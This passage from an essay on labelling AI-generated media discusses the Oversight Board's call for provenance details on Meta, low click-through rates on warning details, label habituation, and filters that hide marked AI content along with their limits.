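The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) calls for separate rules on AI content and a faster response to deceptive examples. It also calls on Meta to show, on a large scale, details of where media came from. These aims are compatible if the details about origin stay in the background and prominent warnings are rare. But a missing warning would then no longer be a clue to whether AI made a post, and Meta would have to judge what is deceptive, as with other harm labels.

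Putting details behind a click keeps the label short, but most people don't click. In the browser data, people opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on 1.6% of identity warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's "Technical Details". Akhawe and Felt conclude that designers shouldn't put anything people need for their decision behind a click. On Meta's fact-checked posts, 3% of Facebook users and 19% of Instagram users clicked "See Why". If AI added a crowd to a photograph, "crowd added with AI" should be on the label itself. The full editing history can go behind the click, for journalists and others who have a reason to look.

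Changing a label's appearance from time to time is the remedy for habituation with the best experimental support. But it conflicts with Irfan's recommendation that labels look and behave consistently across platforms, so that people don't have to keep relearning what they mean. A platform could keep the letters "AI" in one place and vary only the colour or the way the label appears. That might slow habituation, but a feed with 50 moving labels would be very irritating.

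Irfan also wants regulators to require public tests of whether people understand labels, with new tests whenever a platform redesigns its feed. To detect fatigue, those tests should include people who have been seeing a label for months, because someone who has never seen it will almost certainly pay it more attention.

### Filters that need no attention

Software can act on marks even if people stop noticing them. Helberger and colleagues suggest letting people filter out AI content, give it lower priority or opt out of it. Someone could make that choice once instead of judging 50 labels a day. If the metadata recorded what the AI did, they could hide fully generated videos but keep retouched photographs.

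A filter can still hide only the AI content that is marked. If half the posts in a feed are AI-made and a third of those are marked, 40% of the posts left after filtering are AI-made, the same share as among the unlabelled posts in a feed that uses labels instead. People who choose to hide AI content might trust the remaining posts more than they should, so the setting would need a name like "hide marked AI content" rather than "no AI".

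The opposite filter, which shows only photographs with a camera's signature, would be much stricter. If cameras signed 10% of genuine photographs, the filter would hide the other 90%. It could suit a picture editor who needs evidence of origin, but hardly anyone would want it for photos from friends.

Filters also give creators a stronger reason to remove marks, because a filter hides marked posts from everyone who switches it on, while a label may only reduce viewers' trust. Filters make mistakes harder to spot as well. Viewers can question a false AI label on a genuine news photograph, but they wouldn't see the photograph if a filter hid it. Platforms could reduce that problem by showing how many posts the filter had hidden and letting people look through them.
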